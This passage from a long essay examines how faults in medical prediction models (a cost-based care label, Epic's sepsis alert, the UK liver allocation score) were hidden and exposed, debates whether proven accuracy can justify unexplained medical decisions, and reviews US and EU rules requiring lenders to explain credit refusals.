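| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% |
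| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% |

These figures are a better guide than the 46.5% to what a new label can achieve, because the simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be. Changing the label still nearly doubled the share.

Doctors did little to correct the bias. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%. This should worry any hospital that relies on its doctors to catch a model's errors, although administrative rules also affected who could enrol.

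Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found the same problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper appeared, the researchers and the company were still working on a version for general use.

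Reading the model's parameters would probably not have revealed the fault, because the model had no weight for race and its other weights could all have been right for predicting cost. The useful fact was that the model had been trained to predict cost, which a buyer could have learned from one line of documentation. This was hardly secret, since the Society of Actuaries had compared the ten most widely used models of this kind by how well they predicted cost. A comparison of scores with illness exposed the bias, and any hospital with both sets of records could have made it.

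Still, knowing the inputs and the label helped the researchers explain the gap. From the outputs and medical records alone, they could have measured it but would have had to guess at its cause.

### A sepsis alert with a secret formula

Sepsis is organ failure caused by the body's extreme response to an infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records, released a model to warn hospitals about sepsis, and hundreds of US hospitals installed it. The model uses a formula that Epic did not publish to give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and a high score triggers an alert.

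Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 from three sites for its sepsis model, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis, and measured an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and often raised false alarms, as Jercich reported at the time in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

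Results at other hospitals varied widely. The meta-analysis combines three studies for a pooled result of 0.65, while *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to pick out among very sick people.

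Epic disputed the 2021 result, and part of the disagreement was about how to label cases of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code is a poor guide to when a patient became ill, and an early warning depends on that timing.

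The model also used antibiotics as a predictor, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This may be another weakness, because a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, and an alert that depends on her order may come too late to be useful to her.

The first version of Epic's model was a logistic regression, so it was a black box mainly because Epic kept it secret. A doctor who had the formula could have noticed the antibiotics input and asked about it. She would still have needed patients' scores and outcomes to calculate the AUC. Hospitals had that data from the day they switched the model on, but they commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients, and the 2021 study took three years to appear. The poor performance went unnoticed mostly because too few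 people measured it, although secrecy did hide a possible cause.

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses boosted trees, which are harder to read than a logistic regression, and each hospital can adjust it to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. Although harder to read, the new version did better at every site, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the trees from that of the other changes.

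The new version still produces many false alarms. With the cutoff set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that would develop in the next 12 hours. The cutoff ranged from 14 points at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss far more cases than it expected. Wong, Currey and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases.

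Even these results may overstate the model's accuracy, because the study counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt a doctor to order both. Sepsis rates did not change after the switch, so any such effect was probably small. The researchers did not study whether the model saves lives. They found no sign that it was notably worse for either sex or for any age or racial group.

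In August 2025, four years after the first study showed the fault, Epic reported that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version of the model.

### A published formula for livers

The UK's liver scheme is the hardest case for anyone who thinks readability is enough. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, introduced it in March 2018 to replace a regional system. When a suitable liver becomes available, a computer calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for each adult on the main waiting list and offers the liver to the person with the highest score. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the benefit as

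benefit = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

According to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, the calculation uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor. It relies on regression models whose weights people can inspect.

Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score disfavours the young, even though they have more years to gain, because both of its predictions stop at five years. Longer follow-up data were not readily available when the developers built the score.

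In an invented example, a woman of 30 would live 2.5 years without a transplant and 35 years with one, while a man of 62 would live nine months without and 15 years with. The transplant would give her 32.5 more years and him 14.25. Under the cap, however, only the first five years count. Narayanan and colleagues put the average predicted survival after a transplant at about 4.5 of those five years for nearly everyone. Her benefit is therefore 4.5 − 2.5 = 2 years and his is 4.5 − 0.75 = 3.75 years, so he gets the liver.

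Since the first term is almost the same for everyone, the score ranks patients mainly by how soon they would die without a transplant. That rule is defensible, but the scheme's stated advantage over the old system was that it also considered survival after the operation.

A patient group pointed out the problem with the cap in 2015, but the developers kept the cap when the scheme began in 2018 and again when they revised the score in 2022. In 2023 the *Financial Times* reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient who had found out about the score by accident. Her liver doctors knew little about it, and when she asked the health service for an explanation, it told her repeatedly that she would not understand. She eventually found an online calculator built by a team led by the surgeon Ewen Harrison. Without knowing the formula, she could see from the calculator's results how much her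 age counted against her. The BBC's *Young people wait four times longer for liver transplants* reported that younger patients were waiting 156 days longer on average than patients over 60.

An expert reading the weights might have seen nothing wrong with the one for age. Younger patients really do tend to live longer without a transplant. The fault was in the definition of benefit, and the patient group found it by reading a description in ordinary language. (The US liver score had a different fault, a disadvantage to women, which comes up later.)

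The score also put some cancer patients at a disadvantage. If two patients had the same test results but only one had liver cancer, the score predicted that the one with cancer would live longer on the waiting list, and so ranked that patient as needing a liver less. For most of the first three years, cancer patients rarely got livers through the score. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) described the problem in a letter to the *Lancet*, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*.

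This resembles the asthma case, except that the fault was hard to see even though people could read the model. The developers had fitted separate equations for patients with and without cancer, using two sets of records. Each equation starts from its own typical patient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Updating parameter estimates results* describes the typical patient without cancer as a 51-year-old man with a bilirubin level of 62, and the typical patient with cancer as a 57-year-old man with a level of 22. Bilirubin builds up in the blood when the liver fails, so the second man's liver was working better. The weights in each equation show how a patient's risk differs from that of its typical patient, so nobody can tell from the two lists of weights alone which of two patients will rank higher. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the way to detect the problem was to run simulated patients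 through the system.

The prediction may partly reflect a real difference between young patients with and without cancer. A reader's reply to Narayanan and colleagues cites defenders of the score, who argue that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Even if the defenders are right, it would be wrong to conclude that getting cancer makes a given patient safer.

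NHS Blood and Transplant re-estimated the weights in October 2022 to correct the fault. In May 2023 it also set the weight for being in hospital to zero in the equations for patients without cancer (NHS Blood and Transplant, *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, 2025). Changes like that are easy to make in a readable model, and the pneumonia researchers valued their additive model for the same reason. But a published formula does not reveal every fault in the software that applies it. In September 2019 an untested change got into the scheme during an update for other organs and stayed there for eight days, altering how many patients appeared on the lists for offers.

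Narayanan and colleagues accept that the scheme saves more lives than the system it replaced, though they suspect this is because it measures need better or shares livers nationally. Before the scheme, 10% to 11% of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to the 2025 review. In the periods since, the share has been between 6% and 12%. The worst period was no better than before the scheme, but these figures also cover the pandemic.

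In March 2025 the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue unchanged. The policy that took effect that October still offers livers according to transplant benefit, and *Acceptance of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (2026) describes the score as part of the scheme.

### What hid each fault

Complexity hid the faults in the pneumonia networks. In the other three cases, the main causes were a poorly chosen label, secrecy, and a failure to test the model or act on a warning.

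| Fault | Could people read the model? | What caused or hid the fault | What exposed it | Would reading the model have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia: asthma lowers risk | No, a neural network | Treatment effect in the data; complexity hid it | Rules learned from similar records | Yes, to someone with medical knowledge |
| Pneumonia: chest pain and lung disease lower risk | No, a neural network | Probably the same; the rules missed it | An additive model two decades later | Yes, as a suspicion to investigate |
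| Extra care: Black patients need to be sicker | No, a commercial product | Wrong label; no one had compared scores with illness | Scores checked against medical records | Not from the weights, but knowing the label would have helped |
| Sepsis: far less accurate than reported | No, a simple form kept secret | Disputed label, secrecy and too little testing | Scores checked against outcomes | Only a possible cause, the antibiotics input |
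| Livers: younger patients rank too low | Yes | Benefit capped at five years; no one acted on a warning | A patient group, then a patient with an online calculator | Yes, from the definition of benefit |
| Livers: cancer seems to prolong survival | Yes | Separate equations; no one had compared them on the same patient | Implausible outputs and few offers to cancer patients | Not from the weights alone |

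## Whether proven accuracy can justify a medical decision no one can explain

Premise 2 of the argument requires an institution to be able to justify a decision to the person affected. A doctor who doesn't know how a model works might try to do this by telling a patient that she recommends the treatment because the model has been right nine times out of ten for people like him. Doctors have long defended drugs in much the same way.

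### The argument from medicine's own history

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London gave a four-step argument that proven accuracy can justify a medical decision no one can explain. He was replying to people who thought hospitals should give up some accuracy to get simpler models.

Medicine knows too little about causes to explain much of what it does. Structural engineers can explain a bridge's shape because they understand loads and materials well enough to calculate how it will behave. Doctors, by contrast, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and still aren't sure why it works.

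Second, plausible explanations have done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until trials showed that this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because people taking the supplements were getting cancer and dying at higher rates than people who weren't. Half of all drugs that reach the last stage of testing fail, even though someone had a reason to expect each of them to work.

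In his third step, London infers that where people understand causes poorly, a careful test of whether something works is better evidence than an account of why it should. His fourth step is that a hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can read it will miss more illness or send more healthy people for tests. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

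London still wants regulators to approve a model only for specific tasks, as they approve a drug for specific conditions, after tests on varied data and a trial comparing it with ordinary care. Hospitals would keep checking it after approval. He argues that the model in the asthma case correctly predicted who would die under usual care, but that using it to decide who needs that care would have been a mistake.

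The historical steps in London's argument are hard to dispute. The fourth step is weaker, because it assumes that the readable model is less accurate. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, object that a simple model need not be less accurate. In the pneumonia data, a readable model did at least as well as the black boxes. The argument applies only after somebody has tried a readable model and found it worse.

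### Why past success should continue

A run of correct results could be luck. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, try to explain what more a doctor needs. On their view, computational reliabilism, she is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. In their example, a doctor can't follow how a program calculates a chemotherapy dose, but she may believe the dose is right if she has good grounds for thinking the program reliable.

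They list four kinds of grounds. Developers can compare the program's outputs with known solutions and with experimental data. They can check whether a result holds when the model's assumptions change, and they can ask experts to judge the system. They can also look at how earlier systems of the kind have performed in use, which is the only one of the four that is a track record in the ordinary sense.

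Durán and Jongsma also argue against explaining a black box with a second program. Suppose the second program shows which features of a mole led the first to diagnose skin cancer. The doctor then has to trust the second program, which she usually can't follow either. This is a good objection to after-the-fact explanations, but it doesn't apply to a model that people can read directly. Durán and Jongsma count insight into a model's workings as a further sign of reliability.

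They also argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an action. Suppose a reliable model predicts a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for the first symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both accept the prediction and put safety first. The model's accuracy supports their shared belief about the risk, but each doctor still has to justify her decision, which she can do in ordinary medical terms.

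### A randomised trial of a black box

The comparison with aspirin has a weakness, because a drug trial measures the drug's effect on patients. Researchers give the drug to a random half of them, so any later difference between the halves that isn't due to chance is an effect of the drug. But they usually test a prediction model on old records, which can show only that its scores correlate with some outcome. A model can predict well without helping patients, for instance if its warning arrives after the doctor has acted.

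But researchers can also randomise the *use* of a model. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, ranks among the areas with the strongest evidence of benefit. The trial used Transpara, a neural network, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) notes. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10.

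Radiologists in the AI group found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026). They also had 44% less reading to do. Screening can find cancers that would never have caused trouble, so more detection is not always better. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next round. These tend to be aggressive, and a good screening programme has few of them.

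*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,915 women. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI (82 cases) and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it (93 cases). The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if, allowing for chance, it raised the rate by no more than 20%. The rate with AI was 12% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the 12% drop as a benefit, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance.

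The result for sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, is firmer. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. The gain appeared across ages and breast densities, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

This largely answers the objection about associations. Nobody can follow how the network turns an image into a score, but the trial measured what happened to women when a screening programme used it. The trial didn't measure deaths, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so it tested radiologists working with a black box. Breast screening is also a favourable case for opaque software, because a radiologist can look at the spot the software marked, and if she recalls the woman, further tests will usually show whether it is cancer. A doctor who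 gets a prediction that her patient will die within six months has nothing comparable to check.

### A record belongs to one version in one place

Aspirin stays the same drug after its trial, but software can be updated. The MASAI trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* (2026) compares that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had detected, up from 87.1%. The share for interval cancers barely changed (44.5% and 45.0%). The update looks like an improvement, but under MASAI's rules a different set of women would now get two readers, and no randomised trial has tested that selection.

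A model can also be more reliable at one hospital than at another. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, an IBM program that recommended cancer treatments and was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and at the Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen. Epic's first sepsis model varied even more, from worse than chance at one site to quite good at another.

London can reply that drugs have a similar problem. Patients in a clinic often differ from those in the trial, and doctors have to guess how age or a second illness will change a drug's effect. But a drug's effect depends mainly on the patient's body, while a model's accuracy also depends on local habits, such as how nurses record a normal heart rate. A hospital therefore needs results from its own patients, for the version of the model it runs, before its doctors can appeal to a track record.

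Randomised trials take too long to repeat for every update to a model. The MASAI trial enrolled its first participants in April 2021, and its final results appeared in January 2026. Cinà and colleagues add that trials are expensive and their participants often unrepresentative. They see explanation tools as a cheap first check that could help developers discard a medically implausible model before anyone tests it on patients, but they don't suggest that explanations could replace trials.

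### When the doctor and the model disagree

A doctor who uses a black-box model has to decide what to do when its diagnosis conflicts with hers. Grote and Berens (2020), in *On the Ethics of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Healthcare*, see this as a dilemma because the model may be better than she is, but she can't examine how it reached its conclusion. They expect the uncertainty to push doctors towards the cautious choice, which can make diagnosis worse. If she defers to the model, it becomes unclear who is accountable, and the patient bears the risk of the model's mistakes.

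Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly for 90% of patients and a doctor does so for 80%, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on 26% of all patients, with the model right for 18% and the doctor right for 8%. If she knows only their track records, she should side with the model every time, and her own opinion adds nothing. But at least one of them is right for 98% of patients, so the two together could do much better than the model alone if she could tell when the model was wrong.

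Supporters of explanation tools hope to recover some of those eight points. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused it. For six of the cases they also saw a model's predictions, and a randomly chosen half of them got heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

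Three of those six predictions came from an ordinary model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which gave participants a fair chance to notice the bias.

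| Predictions shown | Accuracy without heat maps | Accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 2.9 points higher | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased model | 11.3 points lower | 9.1 points lower |

Heat maps made a difference of 2.3 points with the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have had no effect. Even at the top of that range, they would have undone less than two-thirds of the damage.

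This result counts against explanation tools, but it also weakens a common defence of black boxes. Durán and Jongsma want humans to stay in the loop and assess the model's advice critically, yet the participants in this experiment were in the loop and the biased model still misled them. London's defence holds up better because he relies on testing before use, and a test on elderly patients would probably have caught a bias this crude.

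Other results are similar. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own and 87.7% with a model's prediction. Adding a heat map raised this to 88.5%, but the further gain was not statistically significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, so the evidence in this area is generally poor.

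*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports a more favourable result, but its experiment included only cases in which the advice was correct. Under those conditions, an explanation that merely made people more inclined to agree would look helpful. To find out whether explanations help doctors know when to overrule a model, researchers have to include incorrect advice, as Jabbour and colleagues did.

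### Why heat maps may mislead

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, as Cinà and colleagues summarise it, that explanation tools can help people study how a model behaves in general, but not decide whether to trust it about one patient. The doctor usually cannot judge whether a particular explanation makes sense, so she relies on intuition. If a heat map highlights a kidney, she assumes that the model recognised a kidney, but it may have responded to something else in the same part of the image.

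The heat maps can also be inaccurate. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* describes a comparison in which they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease on X-rays. Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of knowing how the model works. A doctor with that impression may be worse off than one who knows she is guessing.

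Cinà and colleagues reply that this criticism applies mostly to images, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, while each input from a patient's records has a clear meaning. If a tool reports that a risk score rests mainly on body mass index and blood glucose, a doctor can ask whether that makes sense for this patient and compare it with the patient's other test results. The doctor may also notice that the model has treated a worrying lab result as harmless. The distinction is reasonable, but these checks depend on the tool naming the factors the model actually used, and Rudin objected that it may not.

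They also reject the analogy with drugs. Hospitals let only specialists operate X-ray machines, because a user has to know how such a machine can go wrong. Durán and Jongsma draw nearly the opposite lesson from MRI scanners, which doctors use responsibly without fully understanding them. The two points are compatible, because a radiographer needs to recognise a blurred or distorted image but can learn to do that without being able to derive the physics. Doctors have no comparable list of warning signs for many black-box models.

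### Values and consent

Rosalind McDougall raised a different worry in 2019, that a model can have a value judgement built into it. A program that ranks treatments by how long patients survive reflects the assumption that longer life matters most, but some patients care more about avoiding suffering.

Suppose treatment A gives a cancer patient an expected 14 months of life, 8 of them with severe side effects, and treatment B gives her 10 months, 1 of them with severe side effects. The program ranks A first. But if she considers a month with severe side effects worth a quarter of a good one, A is worth 6 + 8 × 0.25 = 8 good months to her, and B is worth 9 + 0.25 = 9.25. She should prefer B whenever she values a bad month at less than about 43% of a good one, and the program can't take her valuation into account unless somebody asks her for it.

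Durán and Jongsma reply that the trouble here is the lack of choice, not opacity. A program could list several suitable treatments with their risks and side effects, and the doctor could discuss them with the patient without explaining the algorithm. They are right that making the model readable would not be enough, since a one-page scorecard that ranked treatments by survival would have the same fault. But their solution requires the hospital to know what criteria the program uses to rank treatments. A company that keeps those criteria secret takes the choice away from the patient, and probably from her doctor too.

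The same is largely true of informed consent. Patients who agreed to take lithium could not have demanded an explanation of how it works, because nobody had one, but they could expect to hear about its likely benefits and harms and the alternatives. A patient whose doctor relies on a model could reasonably also want to know that the doctor is using one, what outcome it predicts and how often it is wrong for people like him. A hospital can tell him all of this about a black-box model if it has done the necessary testing.

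The patient may also want to know why his own score is high. If he suspects that an old misdiagnosis in his file raised it, the hospital can correct the entry and run the model again to check. But if he has an unusual combination of illnesses, the hospital may have no record of the model's accuracy for people like him, and its average accuracy for other patients is weak evidence about his case. Premise 2 is strongest for patients like him. A good track record and an honest account of the options seem to be enough justification for a patient who resembles thousands of those in the tests, but a patient with a rare combination of illnesses needs some other reason to accept the decision, and a doctor who can't follow the model may be unable to give him one.

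### Whether doctors face a lower standard

A doctor might not have a good explanation for a decision either. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that critics hold machines to a standard that people have never met. People rely heavily on hunches and first impressions in such decisions, and often make up their reasons afterwards. Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other picture and asked them to justify their choice. Most didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made.

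Zerilli and colleagues don't object to a legal right to an explanation, but they dispute what should count as one. When a judge or an official gives reasons, she briefly states what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, and nobody asks her to explain what her neurons were doing. They think a similar summary should be enough for a model. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to deploy any AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless it could give a "full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli and colleagues warn that rules like this would keep neural networks out of the fields that would benefit most from them.

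In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that black-box models may be as transparent as people but denies that this makes them equally safe to rely on. Human reasoning evolved slowly and is opaque in much the same way in everyone, so people know roughly what mistakes to expect from each other. Models learn from different data, serve different goals and change quickly. A model may therefore discriminate in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Diagnosing pneumonia from thin bones, as in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, is a mistake few doctors would make.

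Hill probably overstates how uniform people are. London points out that nobody knows whether equally qualified doctors would reach the same conclusion from the same facts. A fixed version of a model is more consistent than any doctor. Still, unfamiliar errors are a good reason to test models more rigorously than we test people, and to demand explanations if those would expose the errors, which the heat maps failed to do.

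A doctor who gives a reason can also be held to it later, whereas an after-the-fact explanation doesn't commit a model to anything. In follow-up studies of the face experiment, people who had defended a choice they never made tended to choose that face when they saw the pair again. Their reasons didn't explain the original choice, but they became a fair guide to the next one. Similarly, if a doctor advises against surgery because of a patient's weak heart, then operates on someone with a weaker heart the following week, her colleagues can ask her why. The hospital could itself commit to basing its decisions on stated factors, but it would then need some way to check that the model uses only those factors.

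## Giving a refused applicant the reasons

US and EU law both require lenders to explain refusals. For lenders, this creates a legal duty to do what premise 2 of the argument says an institution must be able to do, which is justify a decision to the person affected. A lender can't meet this duty by citing its model's track record, because the applicant has a right to know why she in particular was refused. If the model is a black box, the lender has to work out the reasons for the refusal before it can give them to her.

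### What an applicant can do with reasons

Suppose a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of a late payment. If she has never paid late, she can look for the wrong entry in her credit file and have it corrected. If she paid late because she was in hospital, she can contest the decision. If she accepts the decision, she still knows what to avoid before she applies again.

Kate Vredenburgh, in *The Right to Explanation* (2022), uses the term "informed self-advocacy" for a person's ability to put her interests to an institution, hold it to account for mistakes and plan around its rules. She thinks an institution owes people the information they need for this when they can't realistically avoid its power. Credit is one of her examples, since many people can't carry out their plans without it.

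She argues that contesting a decision and changing the next one require different explanations. To contest a decision, a person needs to know the rule and why the institution thinks it appropriate. Some employers, for instance, check applicants' credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness. A rejected candidate who learns only that her score counted against her can't say much in reply, but if she knows the employer took it as a sign of trustworthiness, she can object that it isn't one. To change the next decision, a person needs to know what generally produces the result the institution is looking for, such as what helps people repay loans.

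Vredenburgh argues that evidence of unfairness can't replace an explanation, and gives the case of Kyle Behm, who applied for several low-skilled jobs in 2012 and 2013 and got none of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw that the grade might be evidence of discrimination and filed a complaint. Most people don't have a lawyer in the family, and could have the same evidence without realising that there was anything to contest.

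Some philosophers reject a general right to an explanation. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) argues that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* (Taylor, 2023) doubts that anyone can extract the explanations people want from automated systems, and recommends judging the systems by their outcomes. That is good advice for an auditor with thousands of cases, but it does little for an applicant refused a loan because her file contains a stranger's missed payment. The lender's overall results could be excellent despite that error.

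### What US lenders owe

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific, principal reasons in an adverse action notice, or tell her how to get them. It can't just write that she failed to reach the qualifying score.

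The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator, says in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection with repayment is unclear, such as the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender has to explain its own decision, so listing the factors that lowered the applicant's credit bureau score is not enough.

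However, a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Most people can guess what that means. But if the reason given is "number of open accounts", the applicant cannot tell whether she has too many or too few, and with a black-box model the answer could differ from one applicant to the next.

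The CFPB stated in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) that lenders must give reasons for a refusal even if their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. It added in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) that lenders may not simply tick the closest item on its sample form. If a model refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably be too vague. A lender that cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops probably has to name the type of shop instead of writing "purchasing history".

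The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, according to its list of *Withdrawn Guidance*. By their own terms, the circulars imposed no legal requirements. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute and the regulation, neither of which has an exception for complex models, so the withdrawal did not remove it. In April 2026 the CFPB removed liability for disparate impact from Regulation B, but its page on *12 CFR Part 1002* still lists adverse action notices among the matters the regulation covers.

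A US lender that cannot find out why its model refused an applicant still can't lawfully send her a notice with made-up or approximate reasons. The federal regulator no longer clearly states that it will hold lenders to this rule, but state attorneys general and applicants can also enforce parts of consumer credit law, even without the circulars.

### What EU lenders and credit agencies owe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts when a company can make significant decisions about people solely by automated means. It also gives the people affected a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

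A German consumer tried to use that right when a bank refused him credit because of his score from SCHUFA, the country's largest credit agency. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* recounts that he asked the agency how it had arrived at the score. The case raised the question of who had made the decision, since SCHUFA could point out that it only supplied a number, and the bank could reply that it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

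The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), case C-634/21. It held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The court noted that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases, according to Cloisters' *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*. An agency in this position has to explain its scores itself. (SCHUFA reformed its scoring in March 2026, replacing its old formula with a points score.)

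A second case settled what such an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and she could not get an adequate explanation. In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), case C-203/22, the CJEU ruled that the customer must be able to understand which of her data the check used and how. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate.

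The company also can't refuse to explain its decision by citing trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the secret against the applicant's rights. This greatly reduces the opacity that comes from secrecy. Opacity that comes from complexity is harder to reduce, because the explanation has to cover the procedure "actually applied" and still be short enough for an ordinary person to follow.

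The European Parliament and Council's newer *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023) is more specific about credit. If a lender uses automated processing to assess a consumer's creditworthiness, she can demand a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and ask for a review. The lender must also tell her promptly if it rejects her application. These rules apply from 20 November 2026.

Germany's law implementing the directive, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), also regulates scoring. It adds a section 37a to the Federal Data Protection Act (BDSG) that applies from the same date. Under this section, companies may calculate and use scores for contract decisions only if they leave out certain data, including age, sex, name, address, social media data and payments into and out of bank accounts. The points scorecard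 described earlier would break this rule because it gives two fewer points to borrowers aged 52 or over.

People can ask the company that calculated their score for the data and criteria it used, the relative weights of the most influential criteria, how informative the score is, and who received it. They can also contest a decision based on the score and have a person decide. The rule about weights suits a scorecard, where each criterion has a fixed weight. A boosted-tree model has no fixed weights, so a company using one would have to give an estimate or an average.

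The EU's AI Act treats credit scoring as a high-risk use and will add duties such as risk management and technical documentation. These were due to apply in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin (2026). Until then, an applicant's right to reasons depends mainly on the GDPR and the credit directive. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, which include medical devices (National Law Review), the new date is 2 August 2028.

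### Reading reasons off a scorecard

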